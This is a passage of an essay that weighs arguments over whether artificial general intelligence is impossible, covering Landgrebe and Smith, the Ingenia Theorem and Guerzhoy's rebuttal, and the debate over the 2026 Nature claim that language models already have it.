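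Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters as an example of a process that lacks this property. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the gamble seems to pay 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses one has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times their original wealth. The typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

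After 100 rounds, the average wealth across all players is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake. The typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, has about 0.005 times the stake, or half a cent for every dollar. The average is much higher because a few lucky players pull it up. Someone who wins 70 of the 100 rounds ends with about 470,000 times the stake, although fewer than one player in 20,000 does that well. Only about one player in seven wins the 56 or more rounds needed to break even.

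The gamble illustrates non-ergodicity well but step 3 badly. Anyone can write down a complete model of it in one line, and a program could learn the odds by watching past rounds. The model also helps a player choose how much to stake. A player who stakes only a quarter of his wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 or 0.9, and typically finishes 100 rounds with about 1.86 times what he started with. So a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, learn and act in. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, but then non-ergodicity can't be what makes those systems impossible to model.

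Their everyday example has a similar problem. They write that water at rest in an idealised bottle is ergodic and becomes non-ergodic when someone shakes or heats it. But a simple equation predicts fairly well when water heated in a kettle will boil.

### When the world differs from the training data

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to AI through the theory of machine learning. A model learns by reducing its average error on a sample of data. That average is a good estimate of its future error only if the future data come from the same probability distribution. They argue that a non-ergodic process violates this condition, because the data a model receives in use never come from the distribution it was trained on. If so, low error in training does not guarantee low error in use.

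This step confuses non-ergodicity with a distribution that changes over time. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. Across both possibilities half the tosses are heads, but any actual sequence settles near 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet its distribution never changes, and ten tosses are almost always enough to tell which coin it is. A climate that repeats the same year forever is ergodic, because its average temperature over a long period equals the average over all dates, but a model trained only in July will do badly in January. Non-ergodicity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the distribution to change.

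Landgrebe and Smith could drop ergodicity and argue only from changes in distribution, which are a real problem for machine learning. They would still have to show that success after such a change is impossible, not just that it isn't guaranteed. A driver who learned in Arizona has no guarantee of coping with snow in Norway, but many such drivers manage. How badly a model does after a change depends on what the old and new situations have in common, and on whether the model can adjust during use.

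People also learn from the past and then meet situations that their past didn't contain, so the argument seems to count against human learning too. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what they mean by intelligence. "Without any preparation" is hard to believe, since paramedics train for emergencies and even toddlers have had years of practice. The rest of the reply is consistent, because they hold that the brain is itself a complex system and doesn't cope by fitting a model to a sample, so a limit on mathematical models isn't a limit on brains.

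However, the reply means Landgrebe and Smith have to show why no program could do whatever the brain does. If a brain can handle a non-ergodic world, then some physical systems that learn from experience can, and theorems about averages don't explain why a program couldn't.

### Does AGI need an exact model?

The book says that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, and that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks. Rapaport thinks this is the book's main mistake. An emulation in his sense copies how a system does something, perhaps down to the same algorithm, while a simulation only has to produce the same results. He says most AI researchers want a simulation. There is also no generic human brain to emulate, only a range of human ability, and an AGI would just have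 to fall within that range.

Rapaport notes that every useful model leaves things out. A balloonist who tried to track each atom of gas would fly worse than one who watched the temperature. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't meet that standard. A more sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. People constantly act on incomplete knowledge of a complicated world, so it's unclear why a machine would need complete knowledge.

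The book answers that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail because its results deviate exponentially from reality. This does happen with weather models, which is why nobody can forecast rain on a particular afternoon three months away. But AGI requires behaviour of the right kind, not a forecast of what one particular person will do. A weather model that has diverged from the real weather still produces realistic storms and cold fronts. Likewise, a simulated accountant might soon be having a different day from the accountant she was copied from and still do the accounts.

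Rapaport also objects to the book's use of the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossible for "a priori reasons of mathematics", and compare this with Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. He distinguishes a "logical cannot" from an "epistemic cannot", and argues that the book asserts the first but supports only the second, with phrases such as "any existing form of mathematics". Landgrebe and Smith reply that modelling complex systems would take a bigger discovery than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that Heisenberg and Feynman had ruled such a discovery out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and adds that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either.

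He compares the argument to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. This is a fair reply to a claim of impossibility, though it doesn't show that anyone has found another way to build AGI. In 2023 Rapaport doubted that neural networks alone would be enough, and expected AGI to also need explicit common-sense knowledge.

One of the book's more specific claims looks weaker now. According to Rapaport's quotations, the book held that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation taken as a whole. By 2026, millions of people were having long conversations with such networks. Landgrebe and Smith can insist on the word "any", since the networks still make mistakes in some conversations, but people make mistakes in conversation too. The book also says that mastery of language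 is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so progress in conversation is a bigger problem for Landgrebe and Smith than for critics who never thought language was enough.

### Simulating a brain

Some defenders of AGI argue that the brain is a physical system and that a computer can simulate any physical system, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. The second premise is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system.

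Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and accept that the brain is physical. They have three answers to the rest:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
- A simulation needs the equations that govern the brain and its exact starting state. That means the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all this.
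- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process, so it would not predict an open environment.

The second answer is the strongest, and it refutes the claim that the principle shows how to build an AGI. On this answer, however, the obstacle is ignorance, which is Rapaport's epistemic "cannot". The answer also applies only to copying a brain particle by particle, and nobody trains a language model that way. The third answer seems mistaken as an argument against AGI. Every person follows only one path through life, and no person can predict an open environment. A machine that reproduced one ordinary person's path, talking and solving problems along the way, would have human-level intelligence.

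Their reply to another theoretical argument works better. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a big enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy. Some people conclude that a big enough network could represent intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem assumes a fixed function to approximate and doesn't guarantee that training will ever find the right network. So it leaves open whether anyone can find the program, which is the question at issue.

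### The evidence from benchmarks

Some people point to test scores instead of addressing the theory. Landgrebe and Smith answer them with a case from software engineering. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves one if its code changes pass the project's own tests. Companies mostly reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, where the best scores reached about 80%.

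In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting that score. As Landgrebe and Smith recount, its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The staff also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, presumably because the solutions were in their training data.

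Memorised solutions make the score too high, but the flaws include tests that reject correct solutions, which make it too low. The 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model kept getting wrong, where bad tests were most likely to turn up. The audit shows that the score was unreliable, but not that the models were worse than it suggested.

Landgrebe and Smith then cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark built partly from private code that models were unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release in 2025, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. A more serious weakness is that the 23% figure was about a year old when they published, and they give no later score. If a low score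 on unfamiliar code supports their view, then how much the score changes as models improve matters much more than the initial result.

Their other evidence comes from tests of knowledge and preference. Some commercial models could guess wrong answer options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method of detecting such contamination that worked reliably everywhere. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. (The reference for the Arena finding is a paper with an unrelated title, *Protecting human cognition in the age of AI*.) Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure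 once people aim at it.

They write that bad benchmarks weaken the case that machines have general intelligence but don't show that machines can't have it. In a footnote, they even call language models very effective for software engineering when people carefully review the output.

Landgrebe and Smith are less careful when they predict that constantly renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Almost any paragraph of this length is absent from every training set, and language models deal with new paragraphs all the time. A more defensible prediction would be that models fail at new kinds of problem rather than at new examples of familiar kinds. That would be worth testing, but Landgrebe and Smith would need to say beforehand which problems count as a new kind.

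### A proof about learning from data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer what Rapaport missed in the book, a theorem. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning and has much better conditions than any real engineer. Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

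- A situation s is a string of up to n bits. A behaviour b is also a string of bits, and B is the set of all possible behaviours.
- For each situation, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in it.
- D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours, and Dr Ingenia can draw as many samples from it as she has time for.
- K is the length of the longest program she has room to store.

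She has to find a program A, no longer than K, which for situations drawn at random satisfies

Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If 32 of 128 possible behaviours are human-like, picking at random succeeds 25% of the time, and a program that succeeds 26% of the time might already pass. Dr Ingenia only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

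The other assumptions are generous too. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. They also assume that the data contain no errors and that Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They reason that if the problem is too hard even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard in reality.

Their result, the Ingenia Theorem, is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². At a billion steps a second, a method that needs n² steps handles 100 bits in a hundred-thousandth of a second, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40 trillion years.

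The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone can sample pairs (x, y) in which y is a single bit, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that this is intractable. The argument then runs as follows:

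1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples, and repeat the whole process enough times to rule out bad luck.
4. If the best program does better than chance, a perfect predictor must exist. If it doesn't, there is none.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so M doesn't exist.

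Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI created in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single human capacity such as language. They say such systems, however impressive they look, will be wrong in exponentially many situations and are at best "decoys". They also argue that building a mind piece by piece won't help, because an efficient way to build and join the pieces would also solve the intractable problem.

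They also think the theorem refutes the claim that AGI is inevitable, because a search is certain to succeed only if one has a tractable method for it. This is a strange standard for predictions, since people can be confident that chemists will find better battery materials without having a method that provably finds them. "Inevitable" is usually an exaggeration of the more sensible forecast that AGI is likely.

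### The arbitrary distribution

Guerzhoy (2024) replied within two months in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, which finds the error in the second step of the proof. M is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof feeds it data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have no connection with human behaviour, and assumes that M will still work. M might learn from human behaviour and fail on these data, so the intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance doesn't prove that learning from human behaviour is intractable.

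The description of the problem therefore uses the symbol D for the distribution of what people do, while the proof uses it for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof can work with the second meaning, but it then shows only that no method can efficiently learn every pattern that a short program could produce. As Guerzhoy says, computer scientists have known something like that since the 1980s. A good cryptographic function, for example, is fast to compute and looks random to anyone who tries to learn it from examples.

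Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to a different task. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The theorem would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although a neural network did it well in 2012. Because the network might merely have got lucky with a hard problem, Guerzhoy adds an obviously easy one that the same proof would rule out, learning to tell pictures that are brighter than average from darker ones.

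This objection seems decisive against the proof. Guerzhoy acknowledges that it leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable, and he considers how someone might repair the argument. Van Rooij has stressed that D isn't completely arbitrary in the proof, since a computer must be able to sample it efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows countless distributions that no human would produce, including ones full of ungrammatical nonsense.

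A better repair would look for human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encrypting a message with a secret key, and nobody could learn to predict the encrypted text from examples. But Guerzhoy points out that predicting such text is an unnatural demand. If the key is missing from the data, no person could predict the text either, and if the data includes the steps of the procedure, learning may become easy. A successful repair would have to find a part of human behaviour that is both impossible to learn efficiently and important to intelligence.

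It would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a structure suited to natural images. No bias suits every distribution, but human behaviour is only one distribution, and a suitable bias for it might exist. Children are some evidence that it does, since they learn to behave like people from a limited sample of what people do, with the help of a brain that evolution has prepared for the task. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that engineers don't have that brain and may never find its bias, which may be true, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

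Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, takes the point about evolution further. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for any physical process, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, or problems that most computer scientists consider intractable are tractable. He thinks the second would be easier to believe. This is a good argument against the broad claim that creating human-level minds is intractable. It works less well against the theorem, because evolution only had to produce something that survived, not match a given set of behaviours, and it had a planet and billions of years.

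Guerzhoy has since published his objection in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that printed the original proof. Van Rooij and Guest haven't changed their position and still describe AI systems as decoys. Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed* lists a 2026 paper in which they discuss what could go wrong when psychologists use AI, and quotes van Rooij's warning against relying on it "as if it's a cheat code". That warning doesn't depend on the theorem, because psychologists have good reasons not to replace human volunteers with a language model even if the model is intelligent, since it may reach the same answers in a different way.

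### Which AGI would be impossible?

Even if both arguments were sound, they would rule out different things, and neither is quite what most people who expect AGI are expecting.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument works only if an AGI must be an exact or nearly exact model of the system that produces human intelligence. Rapaport says that AGI researchers don't describe their goal this way. Companies don't define AGI this way either. For example, a machine could do all the computer work that Greg Brockman of OpenAI has in mind without modelling anybody's brain. The argument applies better to people who hope to live on as digital copies of themselves, because they might not accept a copy that soon starts behaving like someone else.

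van Rooij and colleagues begin with a definition much closer to ordinary usage. They describe AGI as able to use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems, as a chess player can also work out why her opponent has stormed out of the room and later put the scene in a novel. But the formal problem replaces this with matching human behaviour slightly more often than chance. Nobody would call a program an AGI because it behaved like a human 26% of the time when random choice would manage 25%. And a system that proved theorems and ran a company in ways no human would think of might fail to be human-like while doing everything Brockman asks for.

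The low standard would be an advantage if the theorem held for human data, since a machine that can't be even slightly human-like can't be very human-like. However, the theorem still wouldn't cover machines that learn other than by imitation. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and developers now train language models partly by rewarding correct solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. Dr Ingenia may use any method, but she succeeds only if her machine resembles people.

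An impossibility proof would worry these developers only if it showed that the particular tasks in their own definition of AGI are too hard for any machine to learn. Proving that AGI is possible may be no easier. Guerzhoy expects any demonstration of a system with human-level language to come before a proof that such a system can exist.

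## The 2026 claim in Nature that AI already has general intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody will ever build an AGI, but Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) think that AI companies already have. Their opinion piece, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist.

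The 2026 argument in *Nature* has two steps. The first is an account of general intelligence that requires less than many people assume. The second is the claim that having general intelligence best explains what large language models do. Critics have attacked both steps, a few of them in *Nature* and many more in comments on philosophy blogs.

### A definition by examples

Chen and colleagues start from the familiar standard of matching humans at almost all cognitive tasks. They then ask for breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and for depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. According to Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, they say that general intelligence does not require:

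- perfection, since even experts have gaps in their own fields;
- mastery of every task, which no human has;
- a humanlike design, since the brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture;
- superhuman ability.

The Nature article gives no exact threshold and says that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, and the article says clear cases like these are enough to judge others by.

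The philosopher Edward Feser objects that Chen and colleagues never state what intelligence is. They do explain "general" much better than "intelligence", which they deliberately leave undefined. A commenter on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* quotes the passage in which they decline to stipulate a definition and reason instead from cases that run "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". The lack of a definition doesn't defeat their argument, because people recognised gold for thousands of years without knowing its atomic number. But pyrite fooled some of them because it looked like the gold they knew. Judging by examples works best for things that resemble the examples, and Chen and colleagues themselves call the intelligence of language models "alien".

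They also assume that humans have general intelligence. Shannon Vallor holds that nobody has it, a view they call coherent but set aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That is a reason to leave the view out of a short article, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Their conclusion therefore depends on the assumption about humans. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too", and Vallor could accept that without changing her view.

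Chen and colleagues think Turing would have shared their assumption. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts this in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Turing asks in his 1950 paper whether machines can think, and Easwaran counts only one use of the word "intelligence" after the title.

### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues claim that current models meet the first two tiers and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, because hardly any human would meet it.

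In March 2025 another group at the University of California, San Diego, reported a Turing test in which each judge compared one person with one machine and decided which was human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time.

A perfect imitation would score 50%, so judges chose the model as the human more often than they chose the real person, which is an odd result for a measure of intelligence. The experimenters had also told the model to adopt a particular persona. Without that instruction, judges picked it only about a third of the time, although the model was just as intelligent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that much cruder programs have fooled people. One of them, Eugene Goostman, pretended to be a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad English and its ignorance. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence, but Chen and colleagues don't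 rely on it alone. They say that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates.

The expert tier is more impressive, and critics mostly question how original the work is. In early 2026, language models produced solutions to several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A study quoted on Leiter Reports found that mathematicians had already published some of the supposedly new solutions, and that the right expert could easily have found the rest. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Terence Tao's view that the models mainly searched and recombined existing techniques quickly. This objection is weaker than it seems, because most mathematicians also spend their careers recombining existing techniques, and Chen and colleagues claim only that the models match the ordinary human standard. The solutions are also poor evidence of what later models can do.

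Another weakness is that some of the evidence comes from different systems. GPT-4.5 did well in the Turing test, while one of the olympiad gold medals went to an enhanced version of Google's Gemini. A team of a good talker and a good mathematician isn't a generalist, so a single system has to have the full range of abilities. This gap is probably easy to close by giving one model all the tests.

One commenter on Leiter Reports goes much further and says that "an LLM" isn't a distinct thing that could have intelligence, because only marketing separates GPT-4 from GPT-5. But the two models have different parameters and answer the same questions differently, so each seems distinct enough to be something that could have intelligence.

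### Inference to the best explanation

The argument from these results to general intelligence is an inference to the best explanation. Someone who reasons this way considers the possible explanations of the evidence and accepts the best one until a better one turns up. For example, a man who comes home to an empty cake plate and a dog with icing on its nose infers that the dog ate the cake. He should change his mind if a video shows his daughter eating the cake and wiping her fingers on the dog.

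Chen and colleagues say that people attribute intelligence to one another like this. Nobody looks inside a new accountant's head to check that she understands tax law, because her conversation and her work are evidence enough. They want the same rule for machines. For the inference to succeed, general intelligence has to beat at least these rivals:

- the model has memorised the answers, or answers very close to them;
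- it recombines pieces of human writing without understanding them, as a "stochastic parrot" would;
- its developers coached it for the tests, so its results won't carry over to real work;
- the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote its training text, or to the reader who makes sense of its output;
- the statistical prediction of words explains everything it does, so there is nothing left for intelligence to explain.

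Probability theory shows what kind of evidence can separate two of these explanations. Let G be the hypothesis that a system is generally good at mathematics, M the hypothesis that it has memorised answers, and E its exam result. Then

P(G given E) / P(M given E) = [P(G) / P(M)] × [P(E given G) / P(E given M)]

Suppose that for a model trained on much of the internet, memorisation starts out ten times as likely as ability. If the exam is old, both hypotheses predict a good result equally well, so the last factor is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds. If the questions are new, suppose an able system would pass 80% of the time and a memoriser 1%. A pass then multiplies the odds of ability by 80, making ability eight times as likely as memorisation. A pass on another independent set of new questions would make it 640 times as likely. These numbers are invented, but they show why success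 on one unfamiliar problem can be stronger evidence of ability than success on a thousand familiar ones.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who commented on both blogs, objects that the starting odds of intelligence differ for people and machines. In his analogy, a customer can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if she knows that people have been filling the shops with realistic fakes. Likewise, the fact that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text is relevant evidence, and using it isn't bias against machines. He is right, and Chen and colleagues are wrong if they want to judge humans and machines from behaviour alone. But unfavourable starting odds are a reason to demand harder tests, which a system could also pass.

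Maudlin denies that any output would be enough to show intelligence. A big enough lookup table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could hold any typed conversation, and nobody would call it intelligent. The table would need about 10⁴²⁹ entries just to cover every possible 300-character message made from 26 letters and a space, while the visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because he only wants to show that intelligence isn't the same thing as behaviour. The example does show that. However, he also says that people attribute intelligence by inference to the best explanation, and the size matters there, because a table that can't exist isn't a good explanation of anything. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can behave well without being that big, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent,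 which is the question in dispute.

### Parrots and interpolation

No model could store a reply to every message, so pure memorisation can't explain how models converse. The parrot hypothesis is more serious. Several people on Leiter Reports state it in statistical terms, saying language models can interpolate between their training examples but not extrapolate beyond them.

Another commenter there, who works on interpreting neural networks, answers that this distinction fails when data have many dimensions. If we record the heights of 1,000 people, the next person to arrive will almost certainly be neither the shortest nor the tallest so far, so predicting something about her is interpolation. If we instead record 1,000 unrelated measurements for each person, the chance that the next person sets a new high or low on at least one of them is about 86%. Models work with thousands of dimensions,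 so nearly everything they do with a new input is extrapolation in this sense.

The same commenter points to induction heads, circuits that researchers at Anthropic found inside language models. Roughly, an induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If a user writes that the capital of an invented country is "Velqua", the circuit can complete the phrase later, although no training text contained it. This simple rule is certainly not understanding, but it works on any words, which reshuffling stored fragments would not explain.

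Chen and colleagues therefore have a good answer to the objection that models only repeat what they have read, but a weaker one to the suspicion that models do badly on unfamiliar *kinds* of problem. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews tasks such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable and making verbs agree with their subjects. Models match and sometimes exceed human performance on these tasks, but they are much worse at real-world inference in ordinary language. If that pattern lasted, it would count against the models' depth.

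### Only one black box

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply that *Nature* printed in April, Vannacci (2026) denies that humans and language models are comparable "black boxes". He argues that intelligence is the only explanation available for what people do, because nobody fully knows how the brain produces judgement and understanding. For language models, he thinks a sufficient explanation already exists, because engineers designed them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by statistical optimisation. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he admits that tracing how a model reached a particular answer is often hard, but says that this makes the model complex rather than mysterious. He allows that AGI may be possible in principle, but thinks that establishing it would require showing that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

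No computer could ever meet this requirement, because a program's code, its data and the chips it runs on account for everything it does. Vannacci's reasoning also implies that if neuroscientists one day explained every word a woman says by the firing of her neurons, they would lose their grounds for calling her intelligent. It seems much more natural to say that they had discovered how her intelligence works.

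"Next-token prediction" also explains less than Vannacci needs it to. It describes what training rewards, much as "survival and reproduction" describes what evolution rewards, but it doesn't explain how a model does long division, just as the evolutionary phrase doesn't explain how a person does. *against llm reductionism* notes that larger models can do things that smaller ones couldn't even attempt, with essentially the same architecture and training process. Next-token prediction describes both, so it can't explain the difference. Bergen told Johnson that he and his colleagues in the field "do not understand why we were successful".

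The part of Vannacci's objection that still holds is close to Maudlin's. People know that a language model learned from human writing, so imitation is a more plausible explanation for its behaviour than for that of a stranger on a train.

### Functionalism and the Chinese room

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, blames the claim on functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does. A mousetrap is the usual comparison. Whether it is a spring on a board or a bucket with a ramp, it is a mousetrap because it catches mice. Similarly, a functionalist might say that pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature distressed and keen to stop it. On this view, a being with a silicon brain would feel pain if it had such a state.

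Salvaggio describes functionalism as the assumption that a machine which consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. That is closer to behaviourism, which considers only inputs and outputs, whereas functionalists also consider what happens in between. Maudlin's lookup table would behave like a person, but it has no beliefs that combine to produce new beliefs, so a functionalist can deny that it has a mind.

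Chen and colleagues needn't accept either theory, since they treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence. But some of their answers sound behaviourist. For example, they answer the objection that language models lack a model of the world by saying that having one takes "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed", an ability the lookup table also has.

Salvaggio's other objection is that the test is circular. Engineers build language models to produce the signs of thought, and functionalists then treat those signs as proof of thought. This circularity is harmless where only the result matters. Engineers design aeroplanes to fly and test them by flying them, for example, and the flight is still real. Salvaggio accepts that only the result matters in programming, where code either runs or doesn't, but not in tasks such as consoling a lonely person, where he thinks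 the words are only worth something if they come from somebody.

He may well be right about consolation, but consolation requires someone who feels something, and Chen and colleagues claim only that the models are intelligent. His objection would work better against the Turing test, because developers can train models to sound human, which is also what the judges reward.

The most famous argument against inferring a mind from behaviour is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People push Chinese questions under the door. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and pushes other shapes back out. The rulebook is so good that his answers read like those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program likewise only handles symbols by their shape, so Searle concluded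 that running a program can never be enough for understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises him as saying that no amount of success in behaviour would settle whether a computer understands.

The standard reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rules, work outdoors and still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply think that his head would then contain two systems, only one of which speaks English. This dispute is hard to judge, partly because the scene is misleading about scale. A large language model might plausibly need a trillion steps of arithmetic for each word, and a man doing one step a second would take about 32,000 years to finish that many. Few people have reliable intuitions about what such a system would understand. Searle could fairly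 reply that his argument doesn't depend on speed.

Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers would be perfect, so better answers can't refute his Chinese room argument, although one enthusiast on Leiter Reports writes that language models have left it "in tatters". He accepted that the room answers Chinese questions but denied that it understands Chinese. His argument is therefore less of a threat to Chen and colleagues than it first appears, because the room has a large part of general intelligence if that means being able to do cognitive tasks. They do have to answer him if general intelligence includes understanding, and Ali Hasan points out on Daily Nous that their reply about world models conflicts with Searle's argument without addressing it.

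### Bodies, initiative and mistakes

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, mostly in a paragraph each. One objection is that intelligence needs a body. They reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to them only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. They blame the objection on anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story finds this charge puzzling because they had defined general intelligence by what humans can do. They could answer that controlling a limb isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to say which tasks are cognitive.

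Hawking is also a bad example because he had a healthy body throughout his childhood. University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* bases its argument for the body's importance on childhood, when people learn by touching, moving and imitating. But that is evidence about people, and if a model has already learned an ability from text, there is another way to acquire it.

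Chen and colleagues reply to the objection that language models don't set their own goals by saying that the Oracle of Delphi could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. A critic on Leiter Reports answers that general intelligence has to cope with new situations, where nobody has specified the task, so a general system must be able to work out what is worth doing. Hasselberger and Lott made much the same point about the man and his omelet.

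Both sides are partly right. A management consultant who starts work only when a client phones is no less intelligent for waiting. But once hired, she has to discover what the client's problem is, and the oracle example doesn't show that language models can do that.

Their answer about learning has a similar gap. Language models need far more examples than children do, and Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if someone invents a new game tomorrow, the faster learner will probably get good at it sooner. On François Chollet's account, intelligence is the speed of learning new skills.

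Their argument about false statements is stronger, though not as strong as they think. They say that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. A commenter on Daily Nous replies that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are shaky. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a supporting experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge. The models tended to give firm ratings even when the evidence was described as uncertain in the material.

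Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour can hide different processes. They compare the models to pigeons that learned in the 1960s to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, but could not reason about people in other ways. But in both cases, further behaviour revealed the difference. An experimenter finds a pigeon's limits by giving it a different task, and the models' ratings revealed their overconfidence. These examples support better tests, which Chen and colleagues could welcome.

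### Do the critics keep retreating?

Chen and colleagues also accuse critics of moving to a new objection each time AI succeeds. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, turns this complaint into a general theory. When something people presume unintelligent behaves intelligently, they accept the performance but call it imitation, so that it no longer counts as evidence of intelligence. He says people have done this to disfavoured groups of humans as well as to machines.

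The complaint is fair against anyone who said a machine would need real intelligence to win an olympiad medal, then lost interest in olympiads once a machine won one. But moving the standard isn't always a fault. Someone who thought chess required general intelligence, and then saw how Deep Blue worked, learned something about chess and was right to drop it as a test. Moving the standard is reasonable if the critic can say what the old test failed to measure, but suspicious if their only objection is that a machine passed it.

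Searle and Maudlin never retreated from their positions. Searle said in 1980, when computers could barely hold a conversation, that no behaviour would be enough. On Daily Nous, someone asked Maudlin whether he would ever call a system intelligent on its results alone, however good, and he answered, "No, of course not." One can object that no test of performance could change his mind, but he has been open about that, and he can still learn from evidence about how a system works inside.

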